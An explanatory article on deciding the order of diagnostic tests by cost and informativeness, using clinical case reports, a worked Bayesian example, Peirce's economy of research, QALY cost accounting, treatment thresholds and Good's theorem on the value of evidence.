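# Ordering diagnostic tests by cost and informativeness: why cheap tests come first and invasive confirmatory tests wait

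## The problem of which test to do first

Diagnosis is the search for the cause of an illness or a fault. A doctor with a feverish patient, or a mechanic with an engine that will not start, usually has several explanations in mind and several ways to check them, and must choose which check to do first. Some checks cost almost nothing, while others cost thousands, take weeks or can injure the patient. People usually start with the cheap checks and leave the invasive ones for later, and researchers in decision theory, operations research and the philosophy of science have tried to work out when this is the right order.

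*COVID-19 mRNA vaccine-related adenopathy mimicking metastatic melanoma* (Prieto, Mannava and Sahasrabudhe, 2021) describes a 48-year-old woman who had a melanoma removed from her left shoulder in Rochester, New York, in December 2020. Surgeons also took out two lymph nodes, one of which held a tiny deposit of cancer. A PET–CT scan, which shows where the body takes up a radioactive sugar, then found strong uptake in her right armpit and neck, a possible sign that the cancer had spread. In January the doctors biopsied one of the right armpit nodes and found that it was reacting to something but contained no melanoma. They then questioned her further and learned that she had received a first dose of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine in her right arm five days before the scan. She received the second dose in her right thigh. Five days later, a new scan showed that the armpit and neck had returned to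 normal, but nodes in her right groin and pelvis were now active.

The answer might not have spared her the biopsy even if the doctors had heard it in time, because she had stage III melanoma and vaccination was only weeks old. But the question costs nothing, and her answer would have given the doctors a harmless explanation for the scan and a reason to repeat it later before taking a biopsy.

In other hospitals the same information did change what doctors did. *Diagnostic pitfalls after COVID-19 vaccination in melanoma and breast cancer patients* (De Bock, Trumpi and colleagues, 2022) describes seven patients in Utrecht with abnormal nodes after the vaccine. Four had further tests, which found no cancer. For the other three, the hospital's specialists reviewed the images again, attributed the nodes to the vaccine and ordered no extra biopsy. *Frequency and Outcomes of Ipsilateral Axillary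 Lymphadenopathy After COVID-19 Vaccination* (Zhou, DeMartini and Ikeda, 2022) reports that 308 of 3,008 women who had breast imaging at Stanford within six weeks of a dose had swollen armpit nodes. Doctors did not refer 259 of them for further imaging. Thirteen women eventually had a biopsy because the nodes persisted, and all the samples were benign. The study covered only one hospital, and Zhou and colleagues still wanted follow-up for women with risk factors, since other groups had found a few cancers in such nodes.

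Radiologists soon made the question routine. The Radiological Society of North America's *Preliminary Recommendations on Lymphadenopathy Associated with COVID-19 Vaccination* recommended that every patient fill in a questionnaire before imaging, giving the date, site, side and type of any recent vaccine. Schiaffino, Pinker and colleagues (2021) recommended much the same for the European Society of Breast Imaging in *Axillary lymphadenopathy at the time of COVID-19 vaccination*, partly to avoid unnecessary invasive procedures.

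### Hypotheses, tests and odds

A hypothesis is a possible explanation, such as that the melanoma has spread or that the node is reacting to a vaccine. A test is any action that yields evidence about which hypothesis is true, such as asking about vaccines, doing a scan or taking a biopsy. The work-up is the whole sequence of tests on one case, up to the decision to stop. The cost of a test is everything someone gives up to get the result, including money, time, discomfort and the risk of injury, measured on one scale where possible.

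The pre-test probability of a hypothesis is its probability of being true before a test, and the post-test probability is its probability once the result is known. The difference between them depends on how often ill and healthy people test positive. Sensitivity is the share of ill people who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. Both are needed to judge a test, because a test that came out positive for everybody would have a sensitivity of 100% but provide no information.

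The likelihood ratio puts the two together. It is the number of times more probable a result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

- for a positive result, sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)
- for a negative result, (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a very short form:

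post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 raises the probability, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

Questions have likelihood ratios, as tests do, and an answer can greatly change the probability of a diagnosis without settling it. Chen and Li (2026), in *Axillary cat-scratch disease*, report on a 67-year-old woman in Taizhou, China, with a fever and a lump in her left armpit. She had blood tests, an ultrasound, a chest CT and three days of an unsuitable antibiotic before repeated questioning revealed that a cat had scratched her three months earlier. That made cat-scratch disease, a bacterial infection that swells the nearby lymph nodes, far more probable. The doctors still removed a node to rule out breast cancer, and found inflammation that fitted the infection. The question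 could have come days sooner, but in Chen and Li's judgement it could not have replaced the biopsy, and they recommend considering biopsy early in such patients.

A conclusive test is one whose result settles which hypothesis is true. Real confirmatory tests only come close to this. Even a biopsy is not fully conclusive, because the needle can miss the diseased part of a lymph node.

### A worked example

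In an invented numerical example, a patient may have a certain illness. Two tests are available, along with one treatment that helps people who have the illness and harms those who don't. Costs, gains and losses are all measured in the same units, and leaving a person untreated has a value of zero.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Pre-test probability of the illness | 10% |
| Cost of the cheap test | 20 |
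| Sensitivity of the cheap test | 95% |
| Specificity of the cheap test | 60% |
| Cost of the conclusive test | 500 |
| Treating an ill person | gain of 8,000 |
| Treating a healthy person | loss of 2,000 |

Of 1,000 such patients, 100 are ill, and 95 of those test positive on the cheap test. The other 900 are healthy, but because the test's specificity is only 60%, 360 of them also test positive. Only 95 of the 455 positive results are correct, so the post-test probability after a positive result is about 21%. Of the 545 patients who test negative, 5 are ill, so the post-test probability after a negative result is about 0.9%.

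The odds form gives the same answers. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.95 ÷ 0.40, or 2.375. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by this gives odds of 0.264, which is a probability of 21%. The likelihood ratio of a negative result is 0.05 ÷ 0.60, or one twelfth, which lowers the odds to 0.0093, a probability of 0.9%.

So this test is poor at confirming the illness, since nearly four in five people who test positive are healthy, but good at making it improbable, since a negative result cuts the odds twelvefold. Whether the 21% probability of illness after a positive result is high enough to treat straight away depends on the treatment threshold, the probability above which treating is better than not treating. Whether either test is worth its cost depends on its value of information, which is how much knowing the result is expected to improve the final decision.

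### What the order changes

If doctors are going to do every test on their list whatever the results, the order of the tests doesn't affect the final probability of a disease. Gorry (1967) noted this in *Problem-Solving Strategies in a System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, which describes a diagnostic program built at MIT. For a fixed set of findings, the order in which they come in changes only the running probability along the way.

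The odds form shows why, because the order of multiplication does not affect a product. Take the positive result above, with its ratio of 2.375, and add a positive result on some other test with a ratio of 3. If the cheap test goes first, the probability moves from 10% to 21% and then to 44%. If the other test goes first, it moves from 10% to 25% and then to 44%. Results that depend on each other need more care, since the second ratio has to allow for the first result, but the conclusion survives. The probability that an ill person shows results A and B together can be split up either way:

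P(A and B | ill) = P(A | ill) × P(B | A, ill) = P(B | ill) × P(A | B, ill)

The same holds for healthy people, so the combined ratio is one number in either order.

In Gorry's version of the problem, no test changes the state of the patient or machine being examined. In practice some tests do, and then the order can affect even the final probability. One of the Utrecht patients, a 44-year-old woman with an early cancer of the left breast, had prominent nodes in her left armpit on ultrasound. The specialists attributed these to the vaccine she had received four days before and to the two needle biopsies she had already had in that breast. The biopsies may therefore have helped to produce what the ultrasound later picked up.

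Apart from such cases, the final probability gives no reason to prefer one order over another. The main reason is that a work-up can stop early. Gorry chose tests one by one, reassessing the case after each result, so that nobody would pay for a test that had become unnecessary. In the worked example, giving all 1,000 patients the conclusive test costs 500,000. Giving all of them the cheap test first, and the conclusive test only to the 455 who test positive, costs 20,000 plus 227,500, or a little under half as much. However, five ill people test negative on the cheap test and go home undiagnosed. Doing the conclusive test first saves nothing on that test, because everyone has already paid for it by the time the cheap result arrives.

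Once testing can stop early, the probability of each disease after each result matters too. Gorry considered shortening the list of candidates by having the program drop any disease whose probability fell below a cut-off, but rejected the idea. An irrelevant early finding, such as a sore ankle in a patient with a bad cough, could eliminate the correct diagnosis. A doctor who rules out a diagnosis after the first result runs the same risk.

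The other reason order matters is that a patient can get worse during testing. The woman in Taizhou still had a fever after three days on an antibiotic that acts poorly against the bacterium behind cat-scratch disease, and her doctors had not yet learned about the cat. She recovered, but in a faster-moving infection a three-day delay can be fatal. The risk of delay favours asking about cats on the first day, but it also counts against any test, however cheap, whose result takes a week.

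### Peirce's economy of research

The idea that cost should determine the order of inquiry is much older than computer-aided diagnosis. In *Lowell Lecture VIII*, "How to Theorize" (1903), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce argued that if one hypothesis takes two or three days to test and another might take a month, the quicker one should go first, even if it seems much less likely.

Peirce's reasoning starts with abduction, his term for proposing a hypothesis. This step only puts the idea on a "docket of cases to be tried" and commits the inquirer to nothing. There are plenty of ideas to try, and each trial uses time and money that could have gone into testing other ideas or producing new ones. The leading consideration in choosing what to try is therefore economy, "of money, time, thought, and energy". Testing unlikely ideas can also help when the trials take little money or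 effort, because it can rule those ideas out early. Peirce's example was the decipherment of cuneiform, where scholars benefited from taking up and soon refuting one or two hypotheses that nobody thought likely.

Peirce also distrusted starting with the most likely explanation. He thought likelihoods were mostly "merely subjective" and reflected the inquirer's preconceptions. He made an exception for likelihoods that are plainly objective and rest on good evidence. For example, he would tell a man who offered to turn lead into gold that he had no time to make gold. But he insisted that even then a low likelihood matters only because it makes the trial a bad use of time.

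The theory behind the lecture goes back to the *Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research*, which Peirce published in 1879 and the journal *Operations Research* reprinted in 1967. The *Note* asks how to divide a fixed budget among several studies. Peirce measured ignorance by the probable error *r* of a result, and defined the "economic urgency" of a study as the usefulness of a small further reduction in error divided by its cost. Under his assumptions this comes to

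urgency = (*h* ÷ *k*) × *r*⁴ ÷ √(*a* + *r*²)

where *h* stands for the value of the effort that better knowledge saves, *k* for the cost of the investigation, and *a* is a constant. The money should go to the most urgent study until its urgency falls to that of the next, and then to both. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, thinks it arguable that economics had seen no modern scientific research before the *Note*, and points to its graphs and its ratio of marginal utilities.

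The formula gives cost less weight than the lecture might suggest. Halving the cost of a study doubles its urgency, while doubling the error multiplies its urgency by between eight and sixteen. A cheap study of something already well known therefore ranks low. In a later passage, *Economy of Research*, Peirce added that as information becomes fuller and more exact, its value rises more slowly and its cost rises faster, so past some point further inquiry is not worth its cost.

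Philosophers of science still use this idea. In *Pursuitworthy Experiments*, Fischer (2026) adopts Peirce's principle that scientists should do the experiments with a high expected gain in knowledge and a low cost, but concedes that it is hard to say in general how to compare the gains and costs of competing experiments.

Peirce's advice carries over to medicine fairly well, with two reservations. First, his distrust of likelihoods goes too far for a field that often has counts to rely on. The Stanford figure of about one woman in ten with swollen nodes after a vaccine is the sort of objective frequency he was willing to use, and the odds form requires a pre-test probability. His advice works best where that probability is only a hunch, because the cost of a test is then often the firmer number. Second, as Peirce partly recognized, the logic of science can wait generations for an answer and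 need not suit a person who has to act now. An untested reading of a cuneiform sign can wait years with little loss, but a patient whose melanoma may have spread needs a decision within weeks, so the cost of the first test should include any harm caused by waiting.

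## What a test costs: money, harm, delay and follow-up

The price of a test is the easiest part of its cost to look up. Discomfort, injury and delay are harder to measure, and the result may lead to more tests. Comparing the overall cost of two tests requires combining all of these somehow.

### Converting harm into money

Health economists often measure health in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as one QALY and a year in poor health as less. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, put a money value on each QALY and define the cost of a test as

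cost = price + λ × expected loss of health in QALYs

where λ (lambda) is the amount that a decision maker would pay for one QALY. In their example of colorectal cancer, λ is $100,000.

One of the tests in that example is colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera. It has a price of $1,400. The instrument perforates the bowel in 0.04% of examinations, and 7.5% of perforations are fatal. Böttcher and Felder assume that the patient otherwise has 15 years left to live. The expected loss is therefore

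0.0004 × 0.075 × 15 = 0.00045 life-years

or about four hours. At $100,000 a year this comes to $45, for a total cost of $1,445. The paper prints the loss as 0.0006 life-years, which would make it $60 and the total $1,460. The discrepancy hardly matters here, because the harm is only 3% or 4% of the price either way.

More seriously, the calculation counts only deaths, leaving out perforations that patients survive and the unpleasant bowel preparation that everyone goes through. If a year of healthy life is worth $100,000, a day is worth $274. For a patient who would give up half a day of healthy life to avoid the preparation and the examination, that burden adds a cost of $137, three times the cost of the 1 in 33,000 risk of death.

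For riskier tests, the expected harm, measured in dollars, can exceed the price. Böttcher and Felder cite a death rate of 1% for invasive coronary angiography, in which a doctor threads a tube into the arteries of the heart. For someone with 15 years left to live, that is an expected loss of 0.15 life-years, valued at $15,000. Even at a tenth of that death rate, the expected loss would be $1,500, more than the full cost of a colonoscopy.

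A test's cost can be expressed as a fraction of the benefit of treatment, rather than in money. For prostate cancer, Böttcher and Felder rely on a urologist's remark that he would do no more than 10 rectal ultrasound scans to find one cancer, even if the scan never made a mistake. They take this to mean that one scan costs a tenth of the benefit of treating an ill patient. In the worked example, where treating an ill person gains 8,000, such a test would cost 800.

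### Costs that depend on circumstances

A single cost figure for each test is accurate only if the cost stays the same whenever doctors do the test. Turney's *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning*, which classifies the costs that arise when computer programs learn to sort cases, lists several situations in which the cost of a test varies.

Some tests share a cost. Once a nurse has drawn blood, a second test on the same sample costs only the laboratory work, so several blood tests done together may cost less than the same tests done separately. The same is true of repairs when a mechanic must open a casing to reach several parts. *The Cost of Troubleshooting Cost Clusters with Inside Information* (Ottosen and Jensen, 2012) gives an example with six possible repairs, each costing 1. Two need no dismantling, two lie behind a cover that costs 1 to open and close, and two lie behind a cover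 that costs 2. A mechanic who judges each repair separately, by its chance of success per unit of cost, starts with one that needs no dismantling and can expect to spend 4.83. Opening the cheaper cover first and trying both repairs behind it, which have a 25% and a 20% chance of fixing the fault, lowers the expected cost to 4.71.

The saving is under 3%, and the mechanic must be able to check whether a repair has worked while the cover is off. If the machine has to be closed first, finding the best order becomes NP-hard, according to *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (2013). This means that no known method is fast for every large machine. Many biopsies resemble this harder case because the pathologist reports after the wound has closed, which gives the surgeon a reason to take several samples at once.

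The cost of a test, or the harm it may do, can also depend on an earlier result. Turney gives the example of a blood test whose cost varies with the patient's age, so the doctor has to know the age first. He also mentions that some patients are allergic to the dyes used in certain X-ray procedures. Asking about allergies gives no evidence about the illness, but the doctor should still ask before the procedure because the answer may change the risk of harm.

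Turney's most awkward case is the exercise stress test, which records how the heart copes with exertion. It can cause heart failure in a patient with heart disease, so its cost depends on the very fact that the doctor is trying to establish. The expected cost is then

price + probability of the illness × harm to an ill patient

Suppose a test of this kind does harm worth 1,000 to anyone who has the illness in the worked example, and none to anyone else. Before any testing, when the probability of illness is 10%, the expected harm is 100. It rises to 209 after a positive result on the cheap test and falls to 9 after a negative one. The patients who most need the second test are therefore also the most likely to be harmed by it. A doctor who does the cheap test first learns both whether the patient needs the second test and how dangerous it is likely to be.

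### Delay

The loss from waiting for a result can exceed the price of the test. In the worked example, treating an ill person brings a gain of 8,000. Suppose each week without treatment reduces that gain by 10%. One patient in ten is ill, so a test that delays treatment by a week loses an average of 80 per patient, four times the price of the cheap test. A loss this large can reverse the best order of tests. The loss is smaller if treatment can start before the result arrives, or if the doctor can send off another test in the meantime.

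People without cancer may also wait a long time for an answer after a positive test. *Performance and safety of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Nabavizadeh, McDonnell and colleagues, 2026) reports on PATHFINDER 2, a study of a blood test that screens for many cancers at once. Some of the researchers work for GRAIL, which makes the test. After a positive result, people who had cancer waited a median of 37 days for an answer, while people in whom doctors found no cancer waited a median of 70. The difference is unsurprising, since doctors can stop looking once they find a tumour but need more tests to rule one out.

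It is hard to say how much these refinements matter in practice. *Cost-Sensitive Classification*, an earlier paper by Turney, compared ICET, a program that learns which tests to order, with programs that could not allow for delays or shared costs. ICET's lead shrank slightly when Turney made every result immediate, and it stayed ahead when he removed the shared costs, so most of its advantage must have come from something other than handling delays and shared costs.

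### False positives and incidental findings

In the worked example, 360 of every 1,000 patients get a false positive on the cheap test. If all of them go on to the conclusive test, following up these errors costs 180 per patient tested, nine times the price of the cheap test. A comparison of whole work-ups already includes this money under the conclusive test, so adding it to the cheap test as well would count it twice.

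Incidental findings are results that call for action but are unrelated to the reason for the test, such as a lump on the liver in a scan for kidney stones. The tests that follow weren't planned, so their expected cost counts toward the test that produced the finding. Researchers call such a chain of visits, tests and treatments a cascade.

Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram*, measured the cascades of care after an electrocardiogram (ECG), a painless recording of the heart's electrical activity. They used claims from Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, to study 110,183 patients who had cataract surgery and no recorded heart disease. Routine tests before this operation do not improve outcomes, but 12,408 patients had an ECG. The other 97,775 formed the comparison group. The researchers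 counted heart-related tests, treatments, visits, hospital stays and new diagnoses over 90 days, and adjusted for differences between the groups, such as age and chronic illness.

Patients who had an ECG later had about 11 more of these events per 100 people than the comparison group. The difference falls to 5 if heart tests done before the operation are excluded, since some of those may also have been routine. These events added $565 in spending per patient, roughly ten times the $51 to $55 charged for the ECG. Only about one patient in 300 received an additional treatment.

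The ECGs were not assigned at random, so doctors may have ordered them for patients whose hearts they were already worried about and who would have needed more care anyway. Total Medicare spending was $1,707 higher per patient in the ECG group, three times the excess in heart care. Ganguli and colleagues recognize that this could reflect unrecorded illness or cascades into other areas of medicine. The $565 is best treated as an upper estimate.

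A similar study, *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2020), found a much smaller effect on spending among 75,275 healthy Medicare patients followed after an annual check-up. An ECG cost $23.11 and led to $9.62 of extra spending. A urine test cost $4.03 and led to $7.46, while a thyroid blood test led to almost no extra spending. There were 6 extra events per 100 patients after an ECG, close to the range in the cataract study, but the extra spending was nearly sixty times lower. This may be partly because the check-up study left hospital stays out of this total and capped the most extreme spending.

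A few expensive cases can account for most of a test's average cost. *Incidental findings on non-contrast abdominal computed tomography in an asymptomatic population* reports an average follow-up cost of 197 Swiss francs per scan. One participant, who had surgery for a liver lesion, accounted for 35,208 of the 44,988 francs spent. Without that person, the average would have been about 43 francs. In *Evaluating the Total Healthcare Cost of Inappropriately Ordered Thyroid Ultrasounds*, 546 unnecessary scans cost $215,670, and the estimated total with follow-up is $576,134. An estimated 22 operations account for well over half of that total. A small study that includes no such case will underestimate the test's cost.

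The number of false positives is a poor guide to the harm they cause, as estimates from *Age-Based Screening for Lung Cancer Surveillance in the US* show. The table gives the paper's modelled figures for people without cancer, per 100,000 people screened.

| Screening for | False positives | Invasive procedures | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 14,700 | 1,200 | 4 |
| Breast cancer | 7,500 | 80 | 1 |
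| Colorectal cancer | 2,900 | 580 | 4 |

The harm and expense of a false positive depend mainly on what doctors do next. Breast screening produces more than twice as many false positives as colorectal screening, but only about a seventh as many invasive procedures. The blood test in PATHFINDER 2 gave 114 false positives among 32,007 people, but nearly half the people with a false positive had an invasive procedure.

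### The dispute over a single scale

*Characteristics of a cost-effective blood test for colorectal cancer screening* ranks every screening strategy by valuing each quality-adjusted life year (QALY) at $100,000 and subtracting costs, a common practice in health economics. Many people will feel that this is wrong, because there is no obvious way to measure a perforated bowel, ten weeks of worry and $1,400 in the same unit. These burdens also fall on different people, since an insurer may pay for a colonoscopy but only the patient can be injured by it.

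Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019) surveyed 376 US doctors for *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings*. Of these doctors, 68% said that such cascades had harmed their patients psychologically, 58% financially and 16% physically. For themselves, 69% reported wasted time and effort, and 45% reported anxiety. These are the percentages of doctors who had ever seen or felt each harm, so they don't measure how often it occurs. The patient figures also rest on doctors' impressions. In PATHFINDER 2, participants reported their own anxiety, and Nabavizadeh and colleagues found no increase among those with false positives.

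The usual reply is that whoever chooses an order makes a trade-off, whether or not they put a number on it. Suppose that two tests are equally informative. Test A costs $1,400 and is harmless. Test B costs $400 but carries an expected loss of 0.01 QALYs. Their total costs are equal when

400 + 0.01 × λ = 1,400

which gives a λ of $100,000. A doctor who starts with B to keep costs down acts as if a QALY were worth less than that, and a doctor who starts with A acts as if it were worth more. Refusing to name a figure does not get either of them out of the choice.

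This is right, but the choice between A and B shows only whether the doctor values a QALY at more or less than $100,000. The doctor's other choices may not fit any single figure. The same doctor might refuse to spend $30,000 to save a QALY when choosing scans, yet spend $400,000 to save one when choosing biopsies. This inconsistency is a good reason to write down a single figure, because moving money from the biopsies to the scans would save more health for the same sum, but it doesn't show what the figure should be.

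Doctors can often compare two tests without setting λ, the exchange rate between money and harm. It matters only when one test is cheaper and the other is safer. A stool test for colorectal cancer costs $19 and carries no risk of perforation, so it is both cheaper and safer than a colonoscopy.

When the exchange rate does matter, someone has to decide whose to use. The urologist's limit of 10 scans was his own. A patient who feared cancer more than the probe might accept 50, which would reduce the cost of the test in the worked example from 800 to 160. The reply also doesn't address the complaint about who bears the costs. Suppose that starting with test B instead of test A saves an insurer $1,000 but exposes the patient to an added risk that is also worth $1,000 when λ is $100,000. The total cost is the same for both tests, but the patient gets nothing in return for the added risk. A doctor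 can at least list the costs separately for each party and try several values of λ to see whether the order of the tests changes. If it does, the patient should know that before agreeing to the first test.

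## What makes a test worth doing

A doctor choosing a test needs to know both its cost and how informative it is. Three common measures of informativeness are the likelihood ratio, the value of information, and the fall in entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty the test removes. These measures can rank the same tests differently, and only the value of information is in the same units as the cost.

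### Uncertainty in bits

A likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the patient's starting probability of illness. In the worked example, a positive result on the cheap test has the same ratio whether that probability is one in a thousand or one in two, so a doctor can't use the ratio alone to decide which of those patients to test.

Entropy does depend on the starting probability. The mathematician Claude Shannon introduced it to study messages sent over noisy channels such as telephone lines. For an illness with probability *p*, it is

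H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

and the unit is the bit. Entropy is one bit when the illness is as likely as not, and zero when the doctor is certain either way. The information from a test is the entropy beforehand minus the average entropy afterwards, with each result weighted by its probability.

At a probability of 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and the conclusive test removes all of it. A positive result on the cheap test raises the entropy to 0.74 bits, because it raises the probability to 21%, which is closer to 50%. A negative result lowers the entropy to 0.08 bits. The average entropy after the cheap test is 0.38 bits, so the test removes about 0.09 bits on average. The cheap test costs 20 and the conclusive test costs 500, so the cheap test removes about five times as many bits per unit of cost.

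A test can remove a lot of uncertainty without being useful. Suppose a patient has one of two viral infections, each equally likely, and the doctor would recommend rest and fluids for either. A perfect test would remove one bit of uncertainty, the most any test can remove from a yes-or-no question. Its value of information would be zero, because both results lead to the same advice.

Guo (1993) makes a related criticism in *Development of the New Best Information Algorithm for a Medical Expert System*. If one test reveals lung cancer and another reveals pneumonia, and the two diseases had the same pre-test probability, the results carry the same amount of information, even though they mean very different things to the two patients.

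### The treatment threshold

To put a value on a test, a doctor first needs to know what to do without it. Let *b* be the benefit of treating an ill person and *l* the loss from treating a healthy one. Treatment is better than no treatment when

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *l*

Solving for *p* gives the treatment threshold:

threshold = *l* ÷ (*l* + *b*)

In the worked example, the threshold is 2,000 ÷ 10,000, or 20%. Four in five patients at the threshold are healthy, but treatment helps an ill person four times as much as it harms a healthy one, so the gains and losses balance.

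Böttcher and Felder credit this threshold to a 1975 paper by the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. In Böttcher and Felder's version, the price of the treatment reduces *b* and increases *l*. If the treatment in the worked example cost 500 more, the benefit would fall to 7,500, the loss would rise to 2,500 and the threshold would be 25%. This price increase would leave the cheap test with no value by itself, because even a positive result only brings the probability to 21%.

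The formula assumes that the illness is separate from the outcome that treatment improves. *The threshold model revisited* argues that this assumption often fails, because many definitions of disease include the outcome. For example, if "ill" means "will have a stroke within ten years", the probability of illness already accounts for the stroke, and including it in the benefit of treatment counts it twice. The worked example avoids this because the patient either has the illness now or doesn't.

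### When a test pays

In the worked example, each patient has a 10% probability of illness. Without a test, the doctor would treat no one, which has a value of zero. With the cheap test, the doctor treats the 455 patients in every 1,000 who test positive. The 95 who are ill gain a total of 760,000, and the 360 who are healthy lose 720,000. The difference is 40,000, so the test is worth 40 per patient, or 20 after subtracting its cost.

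The conclusive test identifies all 100 ill patients and nobody else. These patients gain a total of 800,000, which gives the test a value of 800 and a net value of 300.

A small drop in the cheap test's specificity would make it not worth doing. If the specificity were 58% instead of 60%, the doctor would treat 18 more healthy people per 1,000 tested, and the test's value would fall from 40 to 4, well below its cost.

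Böttcher and Felder give general formulas for the value of a test with sensitivity *Se* and specificity *Sp*:

- below the treatment threshold: *p* × *Se* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*) × *l*
- above it: (1 − *p*) × *Sp* × *l* − *p* × (1 − *Se*) × *b*

Above the threshold, a doctor without a test would treat everyone. Testing then helps the healthy people it spares from treatment and harms the ill people who test negative and go untreated. Both formulas assume that the doctor acts on the result. When a formula gives a negative number, the doctor would do better to ignore the result, so the test's value is zero.

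Setting the value equal to the cost gives the two ends of the range of disease probabilities in which a test is worth doing. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, call the lower end the testing threshold and the upper end the test-treatment threshold. The doctor should neither test nor treat below this range, and should treat without testing above it.

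The conclusive test is worth doing when the probability *p* is between 6.25%, where 8,000 × *p* = 500, and 75%, where 2,000 × (1 − *p*) = 500. The cheap test is worth doing on its own between about 9.8% and 73.8%, so a patient's 10% probability is barely high enough to justify it.

The table treats each test as the only one available.

| Pre-test probability | Bits removed by the conclusive test | Value of the conclusive test | Net value of the conclusive test | Net value of the cheap test |
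|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | 400 | −100 | −20 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 800 | 300 | 20 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 1,600 | 1,100 | 860 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1,000 | 500 | 380 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 400 | −100 | −20 |

The conclusive test removes 0.72 bits of uncertainty whether the probability of illness is 20% or 80%, but it is worth four times as much at 20%, and at 80% it is not worth its cost. A test is most valuable at the treatment threshold, where the doctor is least sure what to do, rather than at 50%, where entropy is highest and the doctor is least sure whether the patient is ill.

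Many doctors would struggle to put numbers on *b* and *l*. An alternative, which Böttcher and Felder credit to Vickers and Elkin (2006), is to start from the pre-test probability and work out which treatment thresholds would make the test worth doing. If the cheap test were free, it would help any doctor whose threshold lay between 0.9% and 21%, the two possible post-test probabilities. A doctor with a threshold of 0.5% would treat whatever the result, and one with a threshold of 30% would not treat on this test alone. Doctors who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about whether to order the test.

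### Good's theorem

A free test seems unable to make decisions worse on average, since a doctor can always ignore the result. The British statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this in his 1967 note "On the Principle of Total Evidence".

Torsell (2024) traces the history of the idea in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence. On one theory of probability, a probability based only on the jockey is just as correct, relative to its evidence, as one based on everything. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

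Good's theorem says that making a free observation and then choosing has at least as high an expected utility as choosing straight away. It has a higher expected utility unless one action is best whatever the result. The proof relies on several premises, which Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, examine in detail:

- The decision maker always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, and knows that this will still be true after the observation.
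- The decision maker updates probabilities by Bayes' theorem.
- The observation costs nothing, including time and lost opportunities.
- Making the observation does not affect anything that determines how well the actions turn out.
- The observation reveals exactly which result has occurred, from a complete list of results that cannot overlap.

The proof depends on a fact about sums, which the cheap test illustrates. Each entry in the table below is the probability of a test result multiplied by the expected utility of an action given that result.

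| Action | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 40 | −1,040 | −1,000 |
| Don't treat | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the test, the doctor has to choose a whole row, and the better total is 0. With the test, the doctor can choose the better entry in each column, which gives 40 + 0 = 40. In general, if *f*(*j*, *k*) is the entry for action *j* and result *k*,

Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*)

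The best entry in each column is at least as large as the entry from any one row, so the best entries add up to at least as much as the best row. Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximize total income. If it chooses the best tax regime for each state, it will do at least as well as if it imposes one regime on the whole country.

The theorem is about averages, but the 360 healthy people in every 1,000 who are treated after a false positive would each have been better off without the test.

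Ahmed and Salow describe two situations in which the premises fail. In one, a clock has a single hand, 60 possible positions and no markings, and a glance reveals the hand's position only to within one step either way. Someone can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the position is odd, or for the same bet on even. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 equally likely, so "even" appears to have a two-thirds chance, and the person bets on even and loses. If the hand is at an even position, the person bets on odd and loses again, so it is better not to look.

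One objection is that the person could work out the answer, because 53 is the only position that leaves exactly those three possibilities. Ahmed and Salow reply that people may not know exactly which positions a glance has ruled out. This is a gap in the theorem, but it probably matters little for most medical tests. A doctor who reads "positive" or "negative" on a laboratory report knows what the result is. A doctor who glances at a faint shadow on an X-ray might be less sure what they saw, but few treatment decisions depend on details too fine for the doctor to see.

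The other exception comes from attitudes to risk. A lottery draws a number from 1 to 100, and people face two separate choices:

| Option | Number 1 | Numbers 2 to 11 | Numbers 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Most people prefer A to B, but D to C. Expected utility theory does not allow this combination, because the two choices differ only in what they pay when the number is above 11, and there both options in each pair pay the same. Now suppose that people can find out, before choosing, whether the number is above 11. If it isn't, both choices become a choice between a certain $1 million and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Whichever they then prefer will conflict with their original preference in one of the two choices, and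 in that choice they would rather not find out.

Some philosophers think that such preferences are irrational, partly because people who have them would pay to avoid free information. Ahmed and Salow don't settle the question. If the preferences are reasonable, a patient who values certainty highly could reasonably refuse a free test that they should take according to Good's theorem.

Decision theories that replace a single probability with a range can also produce exceptions. Good considered probabilities without exact values more fundamental, and used exact ones for simplicity. Ranges are common in practice. A doctor who can only say that the probability of illness is between 5% and 15% can't tell from the worked example whether either test is worth doing, since both have a negative net value at 5%.

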